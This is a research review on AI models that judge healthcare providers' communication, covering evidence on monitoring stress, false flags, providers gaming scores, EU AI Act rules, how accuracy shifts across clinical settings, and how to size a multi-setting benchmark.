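Two meta-analyses cover electronic monitoring at work, which includes logging keystrokes, recording calls and tracking location. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with about 23,000 people. Monitored workers were more stressed (a correlation of 0.11), and monitoring did not improve their performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) found the same correlation with stress in 70 samples, along with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10). The two reviews draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

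A correlation of 0.11 is small. If half of a workforce is monitored, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, instead of 50%. Most of this research involves office work, call centres and laboratory tasks. Recording a conversation about someone's illness seems more intrusive than counting keystrokes, which might make the effect larger. But some clinicians in the 108-visit study told interviewers they soon forgot about the recorder.

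Being wrongly criticised may be worse for providers than being watched. The closest large study of criticism concerns formal complaints. *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise of 7926 doctors in the UK* (Bourne, Wynants and colleagues, 2015) surveyed members of the British Medical Association. Among doctors with a current or recent complaint, 16.9% had moderate or severe depression, 1.77 times the rate among doctors who had never had one. They were also about twice as likely to report thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

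Applying these numbers to judge models would be a mistake. A complaint comes from a real patient and can lead to an investigation that threatens the doctor's licence, while a label of "hurried" does no such harm unless somebody acts on it. The survey also cannot establish cause, since depressed doctors may attract more complaints. Only about 8% of invited doctors completed it. One pattern in the results does apply to judge models, however. Distress was greatest among doctors whose cases had gone to the General Medical Council, the national regulator, which suggests that the consequences of criticism matter a great deal.

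Patient satisfaction scores are a closer comparison, because they also rate a provider's manner and employers already use them. *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care* (Zgierska, Rabago and Miller, 2014) reports a survey of 155 American physicians. Of these, 78% said the ratings had a moderate or severe effect on their job satisfaction, 28% had thought about quitting their job or leaving medicine, and 20% said someone had used the ratings to threaten their employment. Physicians who resented the ratings were probably the most likely to answer, so the true shares may be much lower. Still, the complaints show that a noisy measure of communication can burden providers when it becomes part of their appraisal.

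No study of AI feedback offers comparable evidence. In the ConverSense study, five participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task is, and four rated their overall load below 30 out of 100. This is mildly reassuring about the effort of reading the graphs, but the study didn't measure distress over months of use, and its visits were simulated, with no real patients and no managers involved.

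The interviews with clinicians from the 108 visits are weak evidence about false judgements for a different reason. The example feedback report that Bedmutha and colleagues published includes ratings of irritation, nervousness and sadness, none of which their models could predict, so at least those ratings must have come from human coders. The clinicians' generally positive reactions therefore do not show how they would react to repeated AI mistakes.

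### Checking, contesting and ignoring

Even a provider who feels no distress has to spend time on feedback. In the study with mock-ups, 20 of the 24 providers worried that they would not have enough time to use it properly, especially if they were not paid to do so. When Bascom and colleagues proposed regular guided debriefs, one participant called them "too much of a chore", and the researchers eventually replaced them with a page of quick tips. A clinician in the later interviews expected to look at feedback only once or twice a month.

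False flags would add to this load. The irritation judge would wrongly flag about 13 slices a day. Reading them takes about 18 minutes at 240 words a minute, and replaying them takes 39 minutes. These times cover only one signal and exclude the time needed to write to a manager about a label that seems wrong.

Providers won't do this every day, and research on computer warnings gives a good idea of what they will do instead. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of systems that warn doctors about risky prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient.

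In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians to learn what makes clinicians stop responding to reminders. Each extra reminder in a visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that the clinician would accept a reminder, and clinicians were even less likely to accept repeated reminders. The study was observational, so busy visits might account for some of the drop.

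Unlike these alerts, feedback on communication can arrive after the visit, which would interrupt less and is what providers ask for. Of the 24 providers in the mock-up study, 20 had doubts about a live nudge, such as a smartwatch buzzing during the visit. One found it ironic that a reminder to look at the patient more would make the doctor look away. But delaying feedback doesn't make it more accurate. If most flags are wrong, providers will learn to ignore them, including the right ones.

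Providers who take every flag seriously could benefit from them, but they also bear all the distress that the mistaken ones cause. Ignoring the flags avoids most of this distress but also removes any benefit. Supporters of a weak judge model therefore can't assume that providers will dismiss its errors and still learn from its correct flags. An employer could make matters worse by counting flags that the provider has stopped reading.

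### Talking for the score

Feedback is meant to change how providers talk. The change becomes a burden when it raises a provider's score but serves the patient less well, or when the provider has to keep up a manner that the visit does not call for.

Three of the five ConverSense participants wanted to get the best possible scores, though they also saw a danger in pursuing them. One worked out his scores as percentages of the maximum of six. Another warned that a provider who got full marks might be showing excessive empathy and losing professionalism. The tool gave them little help with improving how they communicated, and one complained that it "never told me how to be warmer".

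A provider in that position can still learn which words raise the score. If a judge model gives higher scores for polite phrases, adding a few to every visit is easier than listening better, and it raises the score equally whether or not the patient feels any warmth. Providers who learned English late might have to work harder than their colleagues to use these phrases, for the reasons given in the previous section.

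Feedback on dominance, for example, could lead a provider to change their behaviour for the worse. The UnBIASED feedback report groups dominance with the "undesired" behaviours, although, as noted earlier, the coding scheme defines it in both favourable and critical terms. A provider who tries to lower their score may do so by interrupting less and listening more, but also by hesitating to tell a frightened patient firmly to go to hospital.

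Experience with other measures gives reason for concern. Bascom and colleagues cite research by Dranove and others on public "report cards" for cardiac surgery, which may have led hospitals and doctors to turn away the sickest patients, whose outcomes would have hurt their ratings. In the survey of 155 physicians, almost half believed that pressure for better satisfaction scores led to inappropriate care, such as unnecessary antibiotics and opioids. Most of the British doctors in the complaints survey said they practised more defensively, for example by ordering extra tests or avoiding difficult patients.

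The surgical evidence is the strongest of these because it concerns doctors' behaviour, while the two surveys rely on self-report. A model that judges communication would create a similar temptation if providers reliably scored worse with some patients. They might avoid patients who are angry, need an interpreter or are about to receive bad news. No study has yet shown this with judge models, and it would be hard to detect in a small trial because providers can only avoid patients if they have some control over whom they see.

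### What providers stand to gain

Many providers want feedback. In the mock-up study, nearly all of the 24 providers preferred a dashboard of their past visits over the other designs, 19 wanted personal advice that they could act on, and 14 prioritised comparisons between groups of patients. One hoped to learn whether they interrupted some groups more than others. Most of the 14 clinicians interviewed after the 108 visits were also interested, partly because they had rarely received feedback since their residency.

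The participants were volunteers, and Bascom and colleagues recruited theirs through a group of clinicians who advise the project, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. The mock-ups in that study also contained invented data, so nobody had to read an unfair judgement of a real conversation. The study is therefore better evidence of what providers hope for than of how they would react to such a judgement.

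Providers' other sources of feedback are not very good, however. Patient surveys arrive months later, and one ConverSense participant said it was impossible to know which patient or visit they concerned. Human observers make mistakes too, and in the Beijing examination described earlier, some teachers were clearly stricter than others. A fair comparison would therefore set a judge model's errors against those of a colleague who observes occasionally, or against having no feedback at all. But a model could make several mistakes a day, while a colleague makes a few a year and can talk about them afterwards.

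Some evidence suggests that AI feedback helps in training. In *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* (2026), students who practised with a robotic virtual patient and received AI feedback scored higher in a later practical examination than students who practised without the feedback. The effect was medium to large, but the researchers did not assign students at random, and the clearest gain was in taking a medical history. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training* (2025) reports that most participating mental health professionals found the feedback accurate and helpful. Experts had rated and refined that feedback beforehand, which is more checking than most hospital tools would get.

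In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of 607 effects from many kinds of task, Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. They argued that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. Labelling a doctor cold seems more likely to shift attention in this way than listing three questions the doctor didn't ask.

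Supporters of AI in the consulting room can also point to trials in which scribes reduced burnout. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues, which compared two scribes, including Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with usual note-writing among 238 physicians. Both scribes improved some measures related to burnout, but both also produced clinically significant errors. In another randomised trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Afshar and colleagues gave a scribe to 66 practitioners in stages. Scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale.

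Less rigorous studies have had similar results. The American Medical Association's *With ambient AI, 93% of doctors can give patients “full attention”* (2025) describes a pilot at Sutter Health, a Californian health system, in which clinicians reported spending less time on notes after hours and showed signs of lower stress. A before-and-after study by Davis and others at the University of Rochester Medical Center found that 49 providers' Press Ganey scores rose after they got DAX, but the study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the rise.

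All these benefits come from having less to type. The scribes in these trials did not rate anyone's warmth, so a hospital could get the benefits without a model that judges communication. Combining the two might even put the benefits at risk, because a provider who suspects that the scribe sends reports to management can leave it off and go back to typing. *Envisioning the Future of Primary Care*, the UnBIASED team's 2025 follow-up with 16 primary care practitioners (Langevin, Mohanraj and colleagues), calls the tool "communication monitoring technology", which would not reassure such a provider.

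### Private feedback and appraisal

The providers in the mock-up study were open to learning from feedback but worried that supervisors or insurance companies could use the data to punish them. They wanted to be free to discuss results informally with colleagues or coaches. In their follow-up, Langevin and colleagues looked for educational strategies to accompany the technology, which fits the providers' preference for using feedback to learn. In the interviews after the 108 visits, several clinicians suggested using the technology in medical education, where students could practise on actors.

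Who sees a label affects all three burdens. A provider can ignore a wrong label that nobody else sees. If the label is used in appraisal, the provider has to contest it or accept the consequences, and has a strong reason to speak in ways that raise the score. The benefits barely change, since a doctor can learn as much from a private graph as from one the employer also sees. A drawback of private feedback is that it does nothing about providers who ignore it, but a flag that is unlikely to be right is a poor way to find them.

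Keeping feedback private is hard, partly because nine of the 24 providers wanted to compare themselves with others, including on institutional and national benchmarks. Such comparisons require somebody to collect everyone's scores, and managers will be tempted to use the resulting database. Clinicians in the later study disagreed about comparisons. One liked the idea of friendly competition, while another thought it could be "scary" for colleagues who are vulnerable to peer pressure. A hospital could show each provider only the group average for comparison and store individual scores only in the provider's own account, which would meet most of the demand with much less risk.

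### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act also treats private training and appraisal differently, at least for systems that analyse the voice. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A system must have a medical purpose to qualify for the medical exception. Telling a doctor that he sounded irritated does not treat anyone, so a system that does this would not qualify merely because it runs in a hospital.

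The ban does not specify how a system infers emotions, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as data about a person's voice or face. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission uses that definition to interpret the ban, and gives the analysis of emotion in written text as an example of what falls outside it. A judge model that reads only a transcript would therefore probably fall outside the ban, even if software had transcribed the speech. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article more broadly.

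The guidelines also discuss a call centre that uses voice recognition to track employees' anger. The Commission considers this illegal, but it would allow such a system for employees' personal training as long as the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot affect assessment or promotion. The American providers made a similar distinction.

A separate part of the Act covers tools for managing workers. Annex III lists systems that employers use to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers as high-risk, whether they analyse voice or text. Together, the rules appear to treat judge models as follows:

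| What the model analyses | Who sees the results | Emotion ban | High-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Employer | Banned | – |
| Voice | Only the provider, for training | Allowed under the guidelines | Yes, as emotion recognition |
| Transcript only | Employer | Outside the ban under the guidelines | Yes, as worker evaluation |
| Transcript only | Only the provider | Outside the ban under the guidelines | Unclear |

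The rows on voice assume that the model infers an emotion. The Act's introductory text gives anger, sadness and satisfaction as examples, so irritation almost certainly counts. Interactivity probably doesn't, and it is unclear whether warmth does. The question would arise for a European version of the Press Ganey system, because the company has not explained whether it would assess tone from the sound of the voice or from the words.

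Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, make human oversight possible, and state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using one. These duties would help with several of the problems above, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a European hospital that appraises its doctors with a transcript-only judge has to comply with data protection and employment law, but the AI Act does not require anyone to tell those doctors how often the judge is wrong.

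## Why a score from one clinical setting may not hold in another

European developers will eventually have to state how accurate their high-risk systems are, but a single figure may not describe a judge model in every clinic. A judge model is context-dependent if its error rates change with the clinical context: the setting, the specialty, the part of the visit, the people in the room, their language and their culture. A hospital that chooses a model for its primary care score and then uses it in the emergency department is betting that the error rates will stay the same. They can change for three reasons:

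- The conversations look different. The new setting has vocabulary, speakers or routines that the model has rarely met, although an expert would judge them by the same standard as before.
- The standard differs. Words that count as poor communication in one setting count as good communication in another.
- The evidence is missing. Whatever would settle the question, such as a tone of voice or a hand on a shoulder, does not appear in the transcript.

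More data of the same type solves only the errors that arise because conversations look different in the new setting. If a model misinterprets the jargon of an intensive care unit, a few hundred expert-labelled examples should correct this. Newer models will need fewer, because their training already includes so much medical text.

An invented example shows why the other two problems remain. Suppose that providers in two settings say "Lie still" to a patient. Experts who were in the room call it domineering in 80% of cases in a family doctor's clinic, but in only 10% of cases in a resuscitation. The model receives equal numbers of cases from each setting, but only the words. It does best by always answering no, which is wrong 45% of the time. Adding a million transcripts would make the estimate of this error rate more precise without lowering it.

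If the prompt names the setting, the model can answer yes for the clinic and no for the resuscitation, and its error rate falls to 15%. Someone still has to tell the model that the standards differ and decide whose standard applies. The remaining errors come from cases where the same words in the same setting deserved different labels, perhaps because one provider spoke harshly and another did not. Only further evidence, such as the audio, could reduce these errors.

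### From the greeting to the goodbye

The context changes even within a single visit. Bedmutha and colleagues compared the start, middle and end of their primary care visits. Balanced accuracy, averaged over nine combinations of model and prompt, was 0.499 at the start, 0.532 in the middle and 0.507 at the end, so average performance at the start was no better than chance. Warmth was most common at the start and dominance in the middle, which makes sense if providers greet patients first and examine and instruct them later.

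These differences are small, and the rarity of some signals makes them less reliable. The benchmark has only two irritated slices, so at least one of the three parts of the visit has none, and balanced accuracy for irritation can't be calculated there. The results at the end may be weak only because the last slices are short. At the start, greetings may be so formulaic that warm and perfunctory ones look alike in print, but this is a guess.

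Warmth is more common at the start of a conversation than in the middle, so a "warm" label is more likely to be right at the start, even if the model is equally accurate in both parts. The same model's "warm" labels would therefore be right more often in a clinic with long greetings than in one with almost none.

Bedmutha and colleagues also looked at the 50 slices that were hardest for the models, about a tenth of the benchmark. Many came from physical examinations, attempts to reassure anxious patients, or talk about frustration with the health system. There are plausible reasons for all three. During an examination, the provider mostly gives instructions, and any gentleness is in how they touch the patient. "It's probably nothing" can comfort a patient or brush them off. And when a patient complains about an insurer and the doctor replies "It's ridiculous, I know", the doctor sounds irritated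 but is taking the patient's side.

If examinations cause the models' errors, the time each specialty spends on them matters, and that time can now be measured.

### Phases and symptoms in 439 transcripts

In *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*, Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026) asked what can be learned from a transcript alone. Their Stanford team (not the Chen and colleagues of earlier sections) used 439 visits, totaling 134 hours, to three ear, nose and throat specialists and one radiation oncologist. The transcripts came directly from DAX, Microsoft's scribe software.

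GPT-5 divided each visit into phases, such as history, physical examination, plan and closing. One of the researchers checked 212 of these against the transcripts and found 94.8% correct, counting both the label and the start and end times. The ear, nose and throat specialists spent a larger share of their visits on examination, while the oncologist spent more on planning and explaining. The researchers acknowledge that, with only one oncologist, the difference could reflect that doctor's own habits.

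The phases also differed in who asked the questions. Clinicians asked most of them during the history and the examination, but patients asked a clear majority while the clinician was explaining things. A judge model that counts asking questions as a sign of dominance would tend to rate the oncologist as less dominant than the surgeons, even if all four treated their patients the same way.

Inferring the patient's condition was much harder. Shortly before 245 of the visits, patients had filled in ten-item questionnaires about their voice, cough or swallowing, scoring each item from 0 to 4. GPT-5 had to predict these scores from the transcript and abstain if it found no direct evidence. It abstained on 63% of the 2,730 items. On the rest, its weighted kappa against the patients' answers was 0.508, and its predictions were off by about one point on average, usually underestimating the symptoms.

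Careless reading by the model could have caused these gaps, so the same researcher checked 120 items by hand. The transcripts supported all 41 predicted scores and all 79 abstentions. Even so, the model's kappa with the patients on this subset was only 0.467. Apparently, the model had read the transcripts properly, but the patients had left some of their feelings unsaid or described them too vaguely. Information about feeling excluded or embarrassed was missing especially often, while practical difficulties, such as not being heard, came up more.

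The result has limits. A single checker who can see the model's answer may be inclined to accept it. Patients who have just written down their symptoms may not repeat them aloud, so the transcripts would omit more symptoms than transcripts from other settings. The study also concerned symptoms and did not rate anyone's manner. But clinicians ask about symptoms directly and rarely ask whether a patient feels respected, so a transcript that misses many symptoms probably misses at least as much of how the patient felt about the doctor.

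Changing the wording of the instructions may lead judge models to abstain more often. The exam-marking models described earlier almost never abstained when the instructions tied abstention to a lack of expertise, but GPT-5 abstained on most items when they tied it to a lack of evidence. The models and tasks also differed, so the wording may not be the whole explanation, but its effect would be easy to test.

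### Five hard cases

The table below applies the three reasons to situations that a primary care benchmark hardly covers. The verdicts in the middle column are predictions. A general model whose prompt describes the situation might do better than one that learned its standard from primary care examples.

| Situation | Judge trained on primary care | Expert in the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Curt orders in a resuscitation | Dominant, cold and hurried | Good leadership, if the right person hears and confirms each order |
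| Silence after bad news | Unengaged, or no sign of anything | Often skilled support, sometimes a failure to respond |
| A parent answers for a child | The provider neglects the patient | Normal with a toddler, a possible fault with a teenager |
| An interpreter in the room | Stilted and repetitive | Good practice, if the provider speaks to the patient in short turns |
| The family hears the diagnosis first | Disrespectful to the patient | Depends on the patient's wishes and on local norms |

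Research on resuscitation supports the experts' judgment of curt orders. *Leadership and Teamwork in Trauma and Resuscitation* (Ford, Menchine and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 16 studies and found that directive leadership worked best when the patient was badly injured or the team was inexperienced. Delegating worked better when injuries were milder or the team was practised. One successful course taught students to decide what to do, tell colleagues to do it, keep statements short and clear, and follow the treatment algorithm. Researchers who adapted a leadership questionnaire for resuscitation dropped its items on consideration for people because they expected such behaviour to matter little under time pressure. RIAS coders, by contrast, rate warmth and respect in every slice.

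A good order uses closed-loop communication. As *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* describes it, the leader addresses a colleague by name, and the colleague acknowledges the order and confirms when the task is done. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight observational studies and found that leaders' communication was associated with team performance in all of them. In one study of videos of 89 real emergencies with injured children, teams completed closed-loop orders 3.6 times sooner than other orders. The studies can't prove that the communication improved performance, since leaders may close the loop more often when things are going well.

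This does not excuse rudeness. *Interprofessional teamwork in the trauma setting* describes a study in which leaders who encouraged their teams improved performance, while those who relied on power and authority harmed it. An expert can hear the difference between a brisk order and a bullying one, even when both use the same words. The benchmark would also need to include real emergencies, because *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* found that trauma teams used closed-loop communication less in real life than in simulations. Most confirmations were just a "yes" or an "OK".

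These studies concern how staff talk to each other, which a model that judges communication with patients should arguably ignore. That is difficult if the transcript doesn't show whom a remark was addressed to. The DAX transcripts at Stanford labelled every speaker as either clinician or patient, so an order shouted at a nurse could look like one shouted at the patient.

Silence is even harder to judge, because a plain transcript leaves it out. In *Silence in Conversations About Advancing Pediatric Cancer*, Rockwell, Woods and colleagues (2022) listened to recordings of 49 conversations held when a child's cancer had got worse. They found 238 deliberate silences of at least five seconds and classed 103 as profound because they occurred near bad news and some sign of shared understanding or emotion. In one exchange, an oncologist spoke 13 words, ending with "I'm so sorry", and was then silent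 for 88 seconds while a parent cried. A plain transcript would make it look as if the oncologist had little to say. DAX gives times only to the nearest minute, so its transcripts could hide most such silences.

Haematologists use the same technique. In *Behavioral Patterns in Breaking Bad News Communication*, an observer noted a doctor leaving pauses so the patient could absorb the news. But silence can also go wrong. *Information-sharing experiences of professionals looking after children with cancer*, a study of an Indian hospital, describes a mother who learned that treatment could no longer cure her child and asked about other options. The doctors stayed silent, and the parents stopped asking questions and left. The observer felt the conversation was unfinished. In *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy*, pauses increased when the relationship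 between therapist and patient was breaking down.

Recording the length of each silence would supply some of the missing evidence but would not settle what the silence meant. *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reviews a project by Durieux and colleagues in which software searched audio for pauses, and a person then listened to the seconds around each one and decided whether it was a moment of connection. In a test on 100 minutes of conversation, the software found all 41 such moments. However, only 587 of 1,000 clips that it passed to the human coder contained a pause. A person still had to make the judgement, which, according to *Silence in physician clinical practice*, depends on gestures, eye contact and culture as well as on the words nearby.

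Even the experts' label "profound" needs some caution. Rockwell and colleagues did not report asking the parents how the silences felt, and all six oncologists were White and worked at one American centre. The study's definition of "profound" also relies partly on what people said within a minute of the silence. A model given the words and timings could apply much of that definition and agree well with the coders, but this agreement would not show whether the parents felt supported.

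The other three verdicts are based on ordinary professional practice and reasoning rather than measurements. When a parent answers for a child, the right standard depends on the child's age. A doctor has to get a toddler's history from the parent, but should usually give a fifteen-year-old the chance to answer. The patients in Rockwell and colleagues' study ranged from infants to young adults, so one ward can need several standards. If a transcript has only two speaker labels, software that labels the parent as the patient would also make a silent child look talkative.

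When providers work with an interpreter, it helps to speak in short turns, wait, and address the patient directly. A model calibrated to the rhythm of primary care visits may rate this as stilted. The interpreter may soften a blunt remark or make a kind one sound less warm. If the transcript contains only the English half of the conversation, neither a model nor an expert can tell from it what the patient heard.

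In some cultures, families expect to hear a grave diagnosis first and to decide how much the patient should learn. A doctor who follows that custom may be respecting the patient or silencing them, depending largely on whether anyone asked the patient beforehand. That conversation could have taken place weeks earlier, outside the transcript. Even with a complete record, experts from two countries might give opposite labels because their values differ, and averaging those labels would produce a standard that neither country holds. A model also should not infer a patient's wishes from their ethnicity, because families within one culture differ too.

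### Moving a benchmark to Japan

The most direct attempt to count what changes between countries comes from a neighbouring task. HealthBench tests how well language models answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria that a good answer should meet. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, had a model decide which parts would suit Japan:

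| | Conversations | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable as they are | 82.1% | 39.1% |
| Suitable after changes | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Unsuitable | 2.7% | 3.8% |

Judging by these figures, people in both countries bring similar problems to a doctor, but what counts as a good answer differs much more. For example, GPT-4.1 advised a Japanese user with diabetes to eat tofu and natto (fermented soybeans), and lost credit because the criterion listed foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Another criterion concerned using a strong steroid without supervision, although the steroid is available only by prescription in Japan.

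The 39.1% figure probably exaggerates the problem. The counts for criteria add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so the model seems to have given one label to each conversation's whole set of criteria. If a set had ten criteria and each had a 91% chance of suiting Japan, all ten would suit it 39% of the time. Japanese medical experts also did not check the labels.

GPT-4.1's score for communication quality fell from 0.762 in English to 0.637 in Japanese. (The Japanese figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 0.586.) Hisada and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between Japanese answers and English criteria, and contrast it with accuracy, which they describe as relatively stable. But accuracy also fell, from 0.604 to 0.536, and the model may write worse answers in Japanese. The study is a good reason to have local experts review the labels before using a benchmark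 of provider communication in another country, though it doesn't show how many labels they would change.

### Could one general benchmark be enough?

One argument for using a single large benchmark is that good communication is much the same everywhere, since patients on any ward want providers to listen, explain and treat them with respect. The Japanese study offers some support, since four in five conversations needed no changes. Bedmutha and colleagues' earlier audio models carried over from the old trial to visits from 2023 on five of seven signals, although none did much better than chance. Splitting a benchmark by setting would also leave fewer examples of rare signals in each part. Irritation is so rare in the primary care collection that most collections a tenth of its size would have no examples of it.

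Clinical settings may share values such as respect but differ in the behaviour that expresses them. A trauma leader can show respect by giving a nurse a clear order, an oncologist by staying silent for a minute, and a paediatrician by turning from the mother to her teenage son. A judge model has to label the behaviour, so its score in one setting may not hold in another. A general benchmark could plausibly cover behaviours that are clear from the words spoken and mean the same thing across settings, such as inviting questions or mocking the patient. It is much less suitable for dominance, hurry and warmth.

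A score from one clinical setting might be good enough for choosing between models. If the same model came first in every setting, a buyer could rely on the ranking even though the error rates varied. But a provider who has just received a flag needs the error rate for their own setting, which a ranking does not give. To find out how far rankings and error rates carry over, researchers would have to run the same judge models on conversations from several settings, with experts from each setting labelling its conversations. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison for models that judge providers.

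## How to build a benchmark across clinical settings

A benchmark covering several clinical settings would apparently be the first for models that judge providers, but researchers already know the common mistakes in building benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 27% relied at least partly on convenience samples, meaning data chosen because it was easy to get, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

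Two medical benchmarks from 2026 handle some of the steps better than most. K-Bench (September) tests chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, and CardioBench (July) tests models on the work of heart specialists. Both evaluate models' own answers, so their scores don't measure how well a model judges providers, but parts of their methods also apply to benchmarks that do.

### Decide what the score is for

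The builders should first write down who will see the labels and what will happen to a provider who gets a flag, because this determines how accurate a model has to be. On average, flags do more good than harm only if their precision exceeds a minimum:

minimum precision = harm of a false flag ÷ (harm of a false flag + benefit of a true flag)

In private feedback, a false flag might do about as much harm as a true flag does good, so at least half of the flags must be right. In staff appraisal, a false flag might do nine times as much harm as a true flag does good, so at least 90% must be right. These ratios are value judgements, and providers and patients should help to set them.

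The ratios also determine how precisely the benchmark has to measure errors. Suppose that providers are hurried in 5% of slices and that a model finds 80% of those slices. A precision of 50% then requires a specificity of about 95.8%, and a precision of 90% requires about 99.5%. Measuring specificity to within three percentage points is barely enough for a target of 50% precision, and far too coarse for a target of 90%.

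*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends matching the judging method to the clinical risk and sending uncertain or high-stakes cases to human experts. If a hospital plans to have people review the model's flags, the benchmark should test the model and the reviewers together, since reviewers may accept wrong flags or reject right ones.

### Define behaviours that raters can point to

Raters have to decide for themselves what a word such as "dominant" means. The primary care recordings came with no formal rating guide. Bedmutha and colleagues explain that each new coder instead learned from earlier ones until they agreed well enough. The meaning of a label may therefore have drifted over time.

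A better item describes behaviour a rater can find in the recording, such as the provider interrupting before the patient has finished describing the problem, or giving an instruction without a reason. A dominance score can then summarise several of these items, and a provider who disputes the score can check each one.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow for this step. Its panel of ten people included clinicians, former patients and two AI developers. They met about every two weeks to decide what a useful benchmark should measure, translate each skill into behaviours visible in a transcript, and revise the questions after trying them on examples. The final form has 47 items. For a model that judges providers, the panel would also need patients from each setting and some of the providers whom the model will judge.

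Specific questions may help the models too. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, had small language models rate simulated conversations by medical and teaching students, then used the ratings to predict an expert's overall mark. Predictions from one model's ratings correlated with the experts' marks at 0.321 when the questions covered general qualities such as empathy and clarity, and at 0.418 when they were based on the experts' own rating forms. The two sets of questions also differed in number and length, so their content may not explain the whole gain.

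Observable items can miss how the patient felt, which is often what matters most. Benchmark developers could ask each patient for one overall rating straight after the visit and store it separately from the item scores. Comparing the two would show whether the items measure anything that patients notice.

### Choose settings and groups

A benchmark should cover the settings where hospitals intend to use the model. It should include several sites for each setting, because with only one emergency department, it cannot separate the effect of emergency medicine from that of the department's own habits. Hospitals should still check the results locally. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, guidance on AI scribes from an American health AI coalition, warns that performance varies with setting, specialty, workflow and patients, and advises organisations to calibrate thresholds to a local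 baseline.

The builders also have to recruit enough people from each group that a model might treat differently, such as providers who work in a second language, because a sample that mirrors the population will contain too few of them. Covering every group in every setting takes many conversations. Five settings and four groups make 20 combinations, which would require 7,700 conversations at 385 each (the number worked out below). The builders could collect fewer by measuring each setting properly and comparing groups across all settings together, but they may miss a bias that exists in only one setting.

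Within each setting and group, the builders should draw visits at random, then draw one slice at random from each visit. If they pick memorable visits instead, bad behaviour will be more common in the sample than in practice, and precision estimates based on the benchmark will be too high.

### Count providers as well as slices

The number of conversations depends on how precisely the builders want to measure an error rate. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives a standard formula for the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Rearranged for sample size, it reads:

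conversations needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) × design effect ÷ margin²

Here p is the expected rate, and the design effect corrects for conversations that resemble each other. Without that correction, estimating a specificity of 0.90 to within 0.03 takes 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or about 385 conversations without the behaviour, in each setting. Estimating a specificity of 0.995 to within 0.0025, as appraisal might require, takes about 3,060.

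These figures assume that every conversation adds the same amount of new information. In practice, two slices from one provider tend to be alike, so the second adds less than a slice from somebody else would. The design effect measures the loss, as *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* explains:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In this formula, m is the number of slices per provider. Earlier sections used the ICC to measure agreement between raters. Here it measures how alike one provider's slices are, from 0 (no more alike than slices from different providers) to 1 (identical). The primary care benchmark has 508 slices from 22 providers, or about 23 each. If we assume an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 22.1 × 0.1, or 3.2, so the 508 slices carry about as much information as 160 independent ones.

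Rating more visits by the same providers would hardly help. At this ICC, 22 providers can never supply more information than 220 independent slices, however many of their visits the coders rate. If each provider did exactly the same thing in every slice, the effective sample size would equal the number of providers, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes for clustered surveys in general.

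An ICC of 0.1 is plausible but uncertain. *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* found 0.08 for patients' ratings of how openly and effectively their family doctor communicated. *Familiarity between patient and general practitioner does not influence the content* reported 0 to 0.115 for the topics that came up in consultations, and *Patient Activeness During Online Medical Consultation in China* attributes about 13% of the variation in patients' activeness to the physician. All three compare whole consultations. Slices from the same visit are probably more alike than separate consultations are, and at an ICC of 0.2 the 508 slices would carry only as much information as 94 independent ones. None of these studies measured how a judge model's mistakes cluster, which matters for its specificity, so the builders should estimate that clustering in a pilot.

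The following table shows what it takes to match 385 independent conversations at an ICC of 0.1, with one slice from each conversation.

| Conversations without the behaviour, per provider | Design effect | Conversations needed | Providers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 539 | 108 |
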